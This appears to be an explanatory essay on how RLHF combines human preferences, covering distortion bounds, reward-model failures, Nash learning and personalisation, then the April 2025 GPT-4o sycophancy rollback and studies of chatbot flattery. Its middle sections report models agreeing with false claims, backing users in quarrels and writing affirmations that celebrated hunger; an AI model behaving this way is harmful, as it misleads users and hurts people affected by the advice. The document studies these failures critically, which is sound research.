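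Each group ranks the answers in the same order in both cases, so the labels are identical if every annotator always picks the answer they value more. The ordinary reward model chooses B, which is much better than A if a paragraph suits almost everyone and much worse if mainly the brevity group cares. Majority labels lead to A, which is better than B only when mainly the brevity group cares. More annotators wouldn't help, because they would supply more of the same labels.

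Real annotators are less consistent, which can be useful. Someone who thinks two answers are almost equally good will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and picks y over z with probability σ(β × (value of y − value of z)). The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β = 5, an annotator picks that answer about 62% of the time when the difference in value is 0.1, and about 99% of the time when it is 0.9.

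With β = 5, the two cases produce different labels. If a paragraph suits almost everyone, the brevity group wavers between A and B while the detail group nearly always picks B, so A wins only 35% of its comparisons with B. If mainly the brevity group cares, A wins 66%. Both the Borda and Copeland rules choose the better answer in each case.

This works only if inconsistent choices reflect indifference. An annotator who is paid per task and clicks quickly may choose inconsistently between answers that matter a great deal to her, and the model would treat her preference as weak. Assuming that β is the same for everyone therefore gives more influence to people who choose consistently, whether or not they have more at stake.

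### How much welfare a method can lose

Even with this assumption, comparisons don't always reveal which answer is best. Suppose β = 10, and a chatbot can give one special answer or any of many ordinary ones. Of every 100 people, 10 value the special answer at 1 and each ordinary answer at 0. The other 90 value the special answer at 0 and each ordinary answer at about 0.022.

The ten nearly always choose the special answer. The other 90 barely care, so they choose an ordinary answer over it only about 56% of the time. Together, the hundred split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair. Average welfare is 0.10 for the special answer, five times the 0.02 for any other, but the labels can't be used to tell which answer is special.

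Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to calculate the worst case for any training method. They call the measure distortion, which is the highest average welfare a chatbot could achieve divided by the average welfare it actually achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people get a fifth of what they could have had. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

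(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For ordinary reward models, they prove that distortion can't exceed the square of this number, as long as training can move the chatbot to any answer.

| β | How often people pick an answer that is better by 0.1 | Best guarantee any method can offer | Proven limit for an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
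| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. This is because a perfectly reliable annotator always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so we can't tell from her choices how much she cares.

The usual penalty for changing a chatbot too much can make the worst case for ordinary RLHF far worse. Suppose β = 10 and almost everyone values a popular answer at 1, a mediocre one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0, while three people in 10,000 value only the niche answer, at 1. If the original chatbot almost never gives the popular answer, the penalty effectively limits the choice to the mediocre and niche answers.

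If annotators almost always see these two answers next to the popular one, the reward model scores them by how often they beat it. Both nearly always lose, but the niche answer wins slightly more often because its three supporters always choose it, so it gets the higher score. The chatbot then learns to give an answer that is worthless to 9,997 people in 10,000, and average welfare is more than 300 times lower than with the mediocre answer.

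That result requires annotators to see the popular answer thousands of times as often as the others. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether ordinary RLHF can perform this badly when developers draw the compared answers from the original chatbot, which is closer to normal practice. These are also worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare a typical chatbot loses. They still make it hard to describe RLHF simply as majority rule, because with the special answer, ten people's strong preference disappears from the data, and with the niche answer, three people in 10,000 prevail over everyone else.

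The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site ranked chatbots with the same Bradley–Terry calculation, so Gölz and colleagues warn that its top chatbot may serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one. They are particularly concerned that the site showed new and highly ranked chatbots more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs visitors see.

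### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Arrow's unanimity condition, also called Pareto optimality, requires a collective ranking to respect any preference everyone shares. An unrestricted reward model meets this condition because, in a complete set of rankings, an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model must score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates each score from the answer's features instead of setting every score separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can produce a model that scores one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

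To make their construction easier to follow, we can call the two features length and sources. A long answer scores 2 for length and 1 for sources, a medium answer scores 1 for each, and a short answer scores 0 for each. Sixty per cent of annotators like length a little and sources a lot, so they rank long over medium over short. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank the answers in the reverse order. The reward model fits these comparisons best with a weight of about 0.27 on length and zero on sources.

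We can now add a slightly edited copy of each answer. The edited short answer is slightly shorter than the original and has slightly better sources. Everyone prefers it to the original, 60% because of the sources and 40% because it is shorter. But the reward model still puts almost no weight on sources and a positive weight on length, so it gives the edited answer a lower score.

The model makes this mistake because it has to fit all the comparisons with one pair of weights. The large differences between long, medium and short answers affect the loss far more than the tiny difference between the two short ones, so the model fits the large differences at the expense of the comparison everyone agrees on.

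Ge and colleagues prove that in this setting, every rule that uses only the majority preference between each pair of answers must sometimes violate unanimity. They design another rule that first enforces every unanimous preference and then applies a version of Copeland's rule.

Commercial reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, and they usually learn the features too. Halpern and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy also found that reweighting the comparisons in the loss can restore unanimity. The proofs show that the failure is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Developers could check their own reward models for it by looking at pairs on which all their annotators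 agreed.

More detailed features don't always help a reward model. If the model can't distinguish two answers, it must give them the same score, which loses information. Once it can distinguish them, it has to fit people's disagreements about them, and majority preferences may form a cycle that no set of scores can match. Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. More detailed features reduced the loss of information but increased the error from fitting contradictory preferences, and the total error was often lowest with moderately detailed features.

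### Nine versions of the same paragraph

A language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer, and adding them can change a Borda ranking. Suppose the developers add eight rewordings of B to the fern example, so the answers are now nine paragraphs, one line and one page. Annotators are evenly split between any two paragraphs, and their other preferences stay the same.

A still has 55% support against every other answer, so its Borda score remains 0.55. Each paragraph has 45% support against A, 100% against C and 50% against each of the other eight paragraphs, so its score is 0.545. A, the one-line answer, now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Eight extra copies of A would also have put A ahead.

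This matters for chatbots, Halpern and colleagues explain, because developers ask a language model for several answers to compare, and the model tends to repeat itself in slightly different words. The number of versions of an answer then depends more on the model than on anyone's preferences, but it still affects the scores.

Near-copies are harder to deal with than exact copies, which are easy to remove. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If the nine paragraphs share the weight of one, B returns to first place. Adding another near-copy then hardly changes the scores.

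The remedy needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and someone has to choose it. A measure based on wording would treat answers that give 1957 and 1963, the rival dates for Malaysia's independence, as near-copies, because they differ by only two digits.

### Nash learning and the worst-off group

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid reducing everyone's preferences to one score. The table shows the average welfare each would produce in the fern example if annotators always chose the answer they valued more. The figures in the last two rows also depend on the developers somehow knowing how much each group values each answer.

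| Method | If a paragraph suits almost everyone | If mainly the brevity group cares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.945 | 0.19 |
| Majority labels | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| Nash learning | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Separate model for each user | 1.00 | 0.685 |

Nash learning from human feedback trains the chatbot through a game instead of by scoring answers. Two versions of the chatbot compete to give the answer that annotators would prefer, and the software looks for a strategy that no rival can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, that strategy is to give it every time, so the chatbot always answers the fern question with A. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, as Ann, Ben and Cleo's do over the township's projects, the chatbot would recommend each of the three projects a third of the time.

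Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best guarantee in their table for every value of β, even when developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour. No alternative beats the Nash strategy on average, not even the answer with the highest welfare. If β = 10, an answer that at least ties with the best one must provide at least a fifth of its welfare. Ordinary RLHF lacks this protection because its scores can be wrong about exactly the answers the chatbot must choose between.

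Despite its worst-case guarantee, Nash learning can do worse than an ordinary reward model. If a paragraph suits almost everyone and annotators choose consistently, Nash learning always gives the detail group the answer they like least, while an ordinary reward model would rank the paragraph first as the compromise.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues argued that RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority, and they proposed MaxMin-RLHF to protect the minority. With this method, developers sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. They then train the chatbot to maximize the lowest average score among the groups.

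If a paragraph suits almost everyone, this works well. The chatbot gives B about 91% of the time and A the rest, and each group gets 0.91. If mainly the brevity group cares, the chatbot gives A 18% of the time and B 82%, and each group gets 0.26. Compared with always giving A, the detail group gains 0.16 per person and the brevity group loses 0.74. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first may accept this, but the brevity group loses a lot so that people who don't care much can gain a little.

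The developers also can't tell from comparisons who is worst off. Adding 0.5 to all of the detail group's scores wouldn't change any choices, because choices depend only on the differences between scores. But it would make the group look much better off, and if mainly the brevity group cares, the chatbot would then give A 64% of the time instead of 18%. The developers have to decide what counts as zero for each group and where one group ends and another begins. A small group with unusual tastes can gain a lot of influence, but only if the developers recognise it as a group.

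### Asking each annotator more than once

A 50–50 split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. These situations look the same if each annotator makes only one choice. Researchers can tell them apart by having each annotator choose twice between similar pairs, such as a formal and an informal answer to two different questions. Indifferent people pick the same style twice only about half the time, while people with strong views nearly always do.

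Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed across a population, if people's preferences depend on an answer's features in a simple enough way. Developers could then aim for the highest total welfare, protect the worst-off group or choose something in between. Other researchers have suggested asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose, because a slow choice may mean they like the answers about equally.

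Developers benefit from the second comparison only if they record that both choices came from the same person and their training method uses that information. Neither ordinary reward models nor Nash learning uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit on distortion still applies to both methods, however many comparisons each person makes. It applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses every majority vote.

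A chatbot therefore cannot always respect majorities and also maximise welfare. When a minority has far more at stake, the best answer for total welfare may lose every majority vote. A method that chooses this answer must overrule the majority each time, and the company would have to defend that decision to users who can see only that most people voted the other way.

### A separate model for each user

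If the chatbot answers the fern question with A for the brevity group and B for the detail group, everyone gets their favourite, and average welfare is higher than any single answer could achieve. Elections can't usually offer this, because a country can't have two pension systems at once.

Training a full reward model for every user would take far more ratings than most people will supply. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers learn a few common patterns of preference from all users, then estimate each person's mixture of those patterns from a handful of choices.

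*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) personalises answers by group. Running Nash learning separately for each group is easy if everyone belongs to only one. But a user might belong to several, such as beginners, parents and retired people, and she can get only one answer. With ten groups, training a separate model for every combination could require 1,024 models, most with very few annotators.

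The method trains one chatbot that takes a user's groups into account. It ensures, for every group at once, that its members wouldn't on average much prefer any fixed answer, or fixed mixture of answers, to what they receive. Each annotator supplies one comparison, and the number of comparisons needed grows slowly as developers add groups, though small groups require more data. Each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, that group's loss shrinks towards zero.

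Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used separate ratings to measure welfare. In the group that did worst under Nash learning, the best single mixture of coffees would have provided 28% more welfare on average. In the group that did worst under the new method, the figure was 8%. These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering an open-ended question. The method can't help if the company's information about its users is unrelated to their preferences, and the company needs to know which groups each user belongs to.

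Coffee is also an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else, whereas many of a chatbot's answers affect people other than the user. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter to a tenant who is behind on the rent. A threatening letter is worth 1 to the landlord and a polite one 0.8, but the threatening letter reduces the tenant's welfare by 0.5. A model trained on the landlord's preferences writes the threatening letter, for a combined welfare of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The landlord gets what he wanted and the tenant is worse off, much as each farmer in the township gets his own road repaired at other people's expense.

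A shared reward model can also fail to reflect this harm, because annotators may think only about what they would want as the user. But the annotators would include tenants as well as landlords, and some tenants would probably rate the threatening letter lower. With a separate model for each user, the tenant has no influence over the letter she receives.

Personal models can also harm their own users. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that these models will narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit personalisation. A company could let users choose the length and tone of their answers while applying common rules to anything that affects other people. It would then need a fair way to write those rules and decide which answers they cover.

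## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and approval that does not serve the user

The methods for combining ratings of the fern answers are all meant to give people what they prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model agreeing with users or praising them when it should correct or question them. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

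### How the update reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data.

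OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a hypothetical example, a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If one change moves a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to the thumbs ratings, the frank answer still wins by 0.675 to 0.6. If a second change moves another quarter, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65. Either change alone would have left the frank answer ahead.

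Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. The company decided to trust the users' approval and launch the update.

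OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the deeplearning.ai website, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

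OpenAI said that launching the update was "the wrong call". It didn't estimate in its posts how many people the update harmed, so the scale of the damage is unclear.

### What an immediate rating leaves out

A user who presses thumbs-up just after reading an answer knows whether it pleased her, but not yet what will happen if she acts on it. Suppose she asks whether she was right to shout at her sister for missing a family dinner. The table gives invented values for two answers.

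| | How it feels at once | Later effect on the user | Effect on her sister | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | +2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Frank answer | −1 | +3 | +3 | +5 |

She rates an answer only by how it feels when she first reads it, so she rates the flattering answer higher. But the frank answer is better for her (2 points versus −1) and much better for the two sisters together.

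More ratings wouldn't correct this, because people who rate a response immediately all leave out the same later effects. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward signal. It relied largely on the same immediate reactions, so the two agreed much as villagers agree about their well when they have all read the same laboratory report.

Immediate ratings work better when users can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Someone who asks for a shorter email can see whether she got one, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Personal advice is much harder to judge immediately, and OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people had started using ChatGPT for it.

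### How often people prefer the flattering answer

Researchers had found signs of this problem before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged the models' answers by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one early version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

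To find out whether human ratings encourage this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer a worker chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect higher scores for fuller answers, because the flattering ones gave arguments and the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering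 answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible, so ordinary flattery would probably score lower.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of answers. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's choices as one remedy. Condorcet's theorem implies that this would backfire wherever a persuasive falsehood fools most of the workers. Real users may do worse than these workers, who didn't hold the misconceptions and had less reason to want agreement.

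Newer research suggests that human ratings are only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three sets of human ratings. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

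| Source of the ratings | All claims by users | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when it was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, and its raters are the most like ChatGPT's because they are real users choosing between answers to their own questions. Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined being the user, and Community Alignment's raters were taking part in a study of differing values. The datasets also contain different questions and models, so the comparison doesn't prove that people are worse at judging answers about themselves, though we would expect this result if they were.

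A weak preference can still have a large effect, as the small lead in the fern scores did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the ratings but didn't train a model on them, so they didn't test this.

### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement affects people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

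The researchers then ran experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to receive agreement or criticism. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single answer. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the people who received agreement with those who received criticism.

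| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

For the final version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read the same answers, labelled as written by either a person or an AI system. People trusted the answers less when they thought an AI system had written them, but the answers influenced them just as much. The researchers also examined the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received answers agreeing with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those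 who had received criticism.

These experiments compare two extremes. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Participants' preference for the agreeable chatbot is also less surprising given that the other one condemned them. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who declined to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are clearer evidence of bad advice, at least for those who accept the forum's verdicts.

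### Flattery in 2026 models

Later models differ widely in how readily they flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and older ones such as GPT-4o, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement with the user's claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, so current training methods don't inevitably produce heavy flattery. Because these messages were a stress test, the rates don't show how often ordinary users receive flattery.

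Every model agreed inappropriately more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came before the message. The increase averaged about 7 percentage points, and was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the users least likely to question themselves got the least help in doing so. The models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

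Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's actual conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions.

### When everyone prefers the worse answer

The annotators in the fern example disagreed, but a flattering answer can fail people even when they all prefer it. If all 100 annotators prefer the flattering answer about the sister, it wins every majority vote and gets the highest possible Borda score. Nash learning and MaxMin-RLHF choose it too, and a separate model for each user would give it to everyone. Arrow's unanimity condition requires a collective ranking to put it above the frank answer. A more representative pool of annotators wouldn't help, because nothing in their ratings favours the frank answer.

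This is Rousseau's worry that people misjudge their own good. Madison's remedy for majority faction doesn't address it, because nobody rating the answer sees a reason to resist. The sister has an opposing interest, but she doesn't get to rate the answer.

Some users complained soon after the April update launched, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the model. People may recognise flattery more easily after several days than after one answer, because constant praise is harder to believe than a single compliment, which might be deserved.

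### Standards for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target of training. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only a rough guide to what someone cares about. Preferences also change when people learn something or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. A system that tries to satisfy people's current preferences may end up manipulating them.

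Ratings can also differ from people's considered views about what should happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. That is evidence about what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should generate those stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

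They propose training each system to meet standards suited to its role. In their view, a good assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, and helps her make an informed choice without making it for her. It gives weight to her deeper values as well as her immediate request, and respects other people's interests. Such an assistant might explain how the sister could see the quarrel, then leave the user to decide whether to apologise.

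Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. Their choices are therefore evidence of how well the answer meets a standard. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence of this, because a user can give one for any reason.

The GPT-4o case suggests that having a suitable standard isn't enough. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company launched the update based on users' approval, without first testing it for sycophancy.

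A badly written standard can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small language model using an AI judge that followed them. Across 20 values, models trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards its opposite. The effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it, but it shows that replacing ratings with principles doesn't automatically prevent flattery.

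### Who decides which preferences to overrule

A company that trains a chatbot to give answers users like less has to decide which of their preferences to overrule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the worry that people become subject to standards they don't share. For example, if an AI system's training makes it refuse to gender an email draft, the writer has to put up with other people's values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses who has the standing to say what it means for users to flourish, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

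This objection has little force against factual correction. A user who is told that her claim is false can still ignore the correction, and if she asked for an honest opinion, flattering her goes against her wishes. Many people don't know they are being flattered. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one.

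The objection is stronger when a chatbot refuses a request or pushes a view about how to live. Whether someone owes her sister an apology depends partly on values, and Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit forum's verdicts as the standard of wrongdoing in their main test. They found similar results with other judges but acknowledge that their work probably reflects American norms. A company that trained its chatbot to follow such verdicts would replace the user's preference with the majority preference of strangers.

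A company could reduce this problem by relying on users' later judgments. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If most users liked an answer at first but regretted following it a month later, the company would have a good reason to discount the first rating. But flattery can distort the later rating too. Someone who has become more certain that she was right may blame her sister for the rift and still be grateful for the advice. The company would also need to follow users' private lives to collect this evidence, which would still leave out the views of other people affected by the advice, such as the sister.

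*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes letting users choose how much the chatbot challenges them, see a brief reason when it does, and turn the challenges down. This works well for someone who knowingly wants encouragement before an exam, but less well for someone who mistakes agreement for an impartial opinion, and it doesn't protect other people affected by the advice. Companies may also have a commercial reason to make the agreeable setting the default. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) responds to the objection that competition will push AI systems towards whatever users reward in the moment, arguing that the harm from flattery could eventually create pressure for change.

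OpenAI responded to the April failure partly by giving more weight to its testers. It committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This is an institutional check on users' approval, and like a two-thirds rule, it can stop good changes as well as bad ones. The testers' doubts in April were vague and mostly about tone, so a company that always deferred to such doubts would probably reject some updates that helped people. OpenAI also promised to test new models for sycophancy, which would give it firmer grounds for overruling users. It promised to explain its updates more fully too, since users can't object to a change they don't know about.

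## Asking the public to help write an AI system's rules

A company that overrules its users' preferences needs another standard for its chatbot, and it can ask the public to help write one. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into technology. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules, and researchers trained a language model to follow the resulting set. OpenAI ran a different kind of survey in 2025 and used it to revise its existing rules.

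### How 1,002 Americans chose rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the Anthropic experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the company's tools didn't allow it.

The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But according to the paper's appendix, participants had to have read about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, so merely having heard of ChatGPT wasn't enough. The sample therefore probably left out many people who encounter chatbots without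 taking an interest in them, for example when they call a bank.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. They read statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" and marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules.

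Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because this kind of training couldn't make a model do it. They were right about the training, but removing the statement meant participants couldn't vote on a serious question about what AI systems should do.

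### The group-aware consensus score

The researchers wanted to avoid a "tyranny of the majority", so they didn't simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

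The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if nobody in one group agrees, however popular the statement is in the other. The table shows three invented statements for a group A of 700 people and a group B of 300.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should refuse to discuss weapons | 98% | 65% | 88% | 0.64 |
| The chatbot should admit its mistakes | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
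| The chatbot should answer with pictures whenever it can | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

More people support the rule on weapons than the rule on mistakes, but the rule on mistakes scores higher because both groups like it. In the real exercise, the lowest-scoring statement to be included scored 0.723, so only the rule on weapons would have been left out. A statement could reach that score with support from about 85% of each group, or from everyone in one group and 72% of the other.

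The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, its written list of principles for its models, and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They didn't choose the resulting cutoff, 0.723, as a measure of sufficient agreement. Matching the two documents made them easier to compare, but it meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's text determined how many the public's text could contain.

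*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because a statement could win a large majority and still fail if the smaller group disliked it. But the score protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of participants were blind, were spread evenly across both groups, and were the only people who opposed the rule about pictures, the rule would still get the highest score in the table. In the real exercise, people with disabilities didn't have to rely on the formula for protection, because other participants supported a rule that the AI should be accessible to them.

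### From statements to a trained model

Some statements failed because few people liked them, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the groups. One was that the AI should put "the interests of the collective or common good" above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped both. The final text favours "the common good between humans", but it has no guidance for when the common good and individual liberty conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

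They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, and about half its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

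The researchers then used Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. A language model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of annotators' choices. In this experiment, the public's principles replaced annotators' judgments only on harmlessness. Human ratings still determined what counted as helpful.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same to isolate the effect of the rules.

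| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (points, with margin of error) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The two models were about equally capable. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test asks questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. For example, if a story mentions an old man and a young man and doesn't say which of them struggled with his phone, a biased model picks the old man. People also rated the models for harmlessness, and one model had a slight lead, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model that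 was, because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

Another test compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model resembled every political group less than the other model did, by 2 or 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it behaved as participants had asked, since they had voted for an impartial AI, a preference that training on their own opinions would have missed.

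### Good rules that produce bad answers

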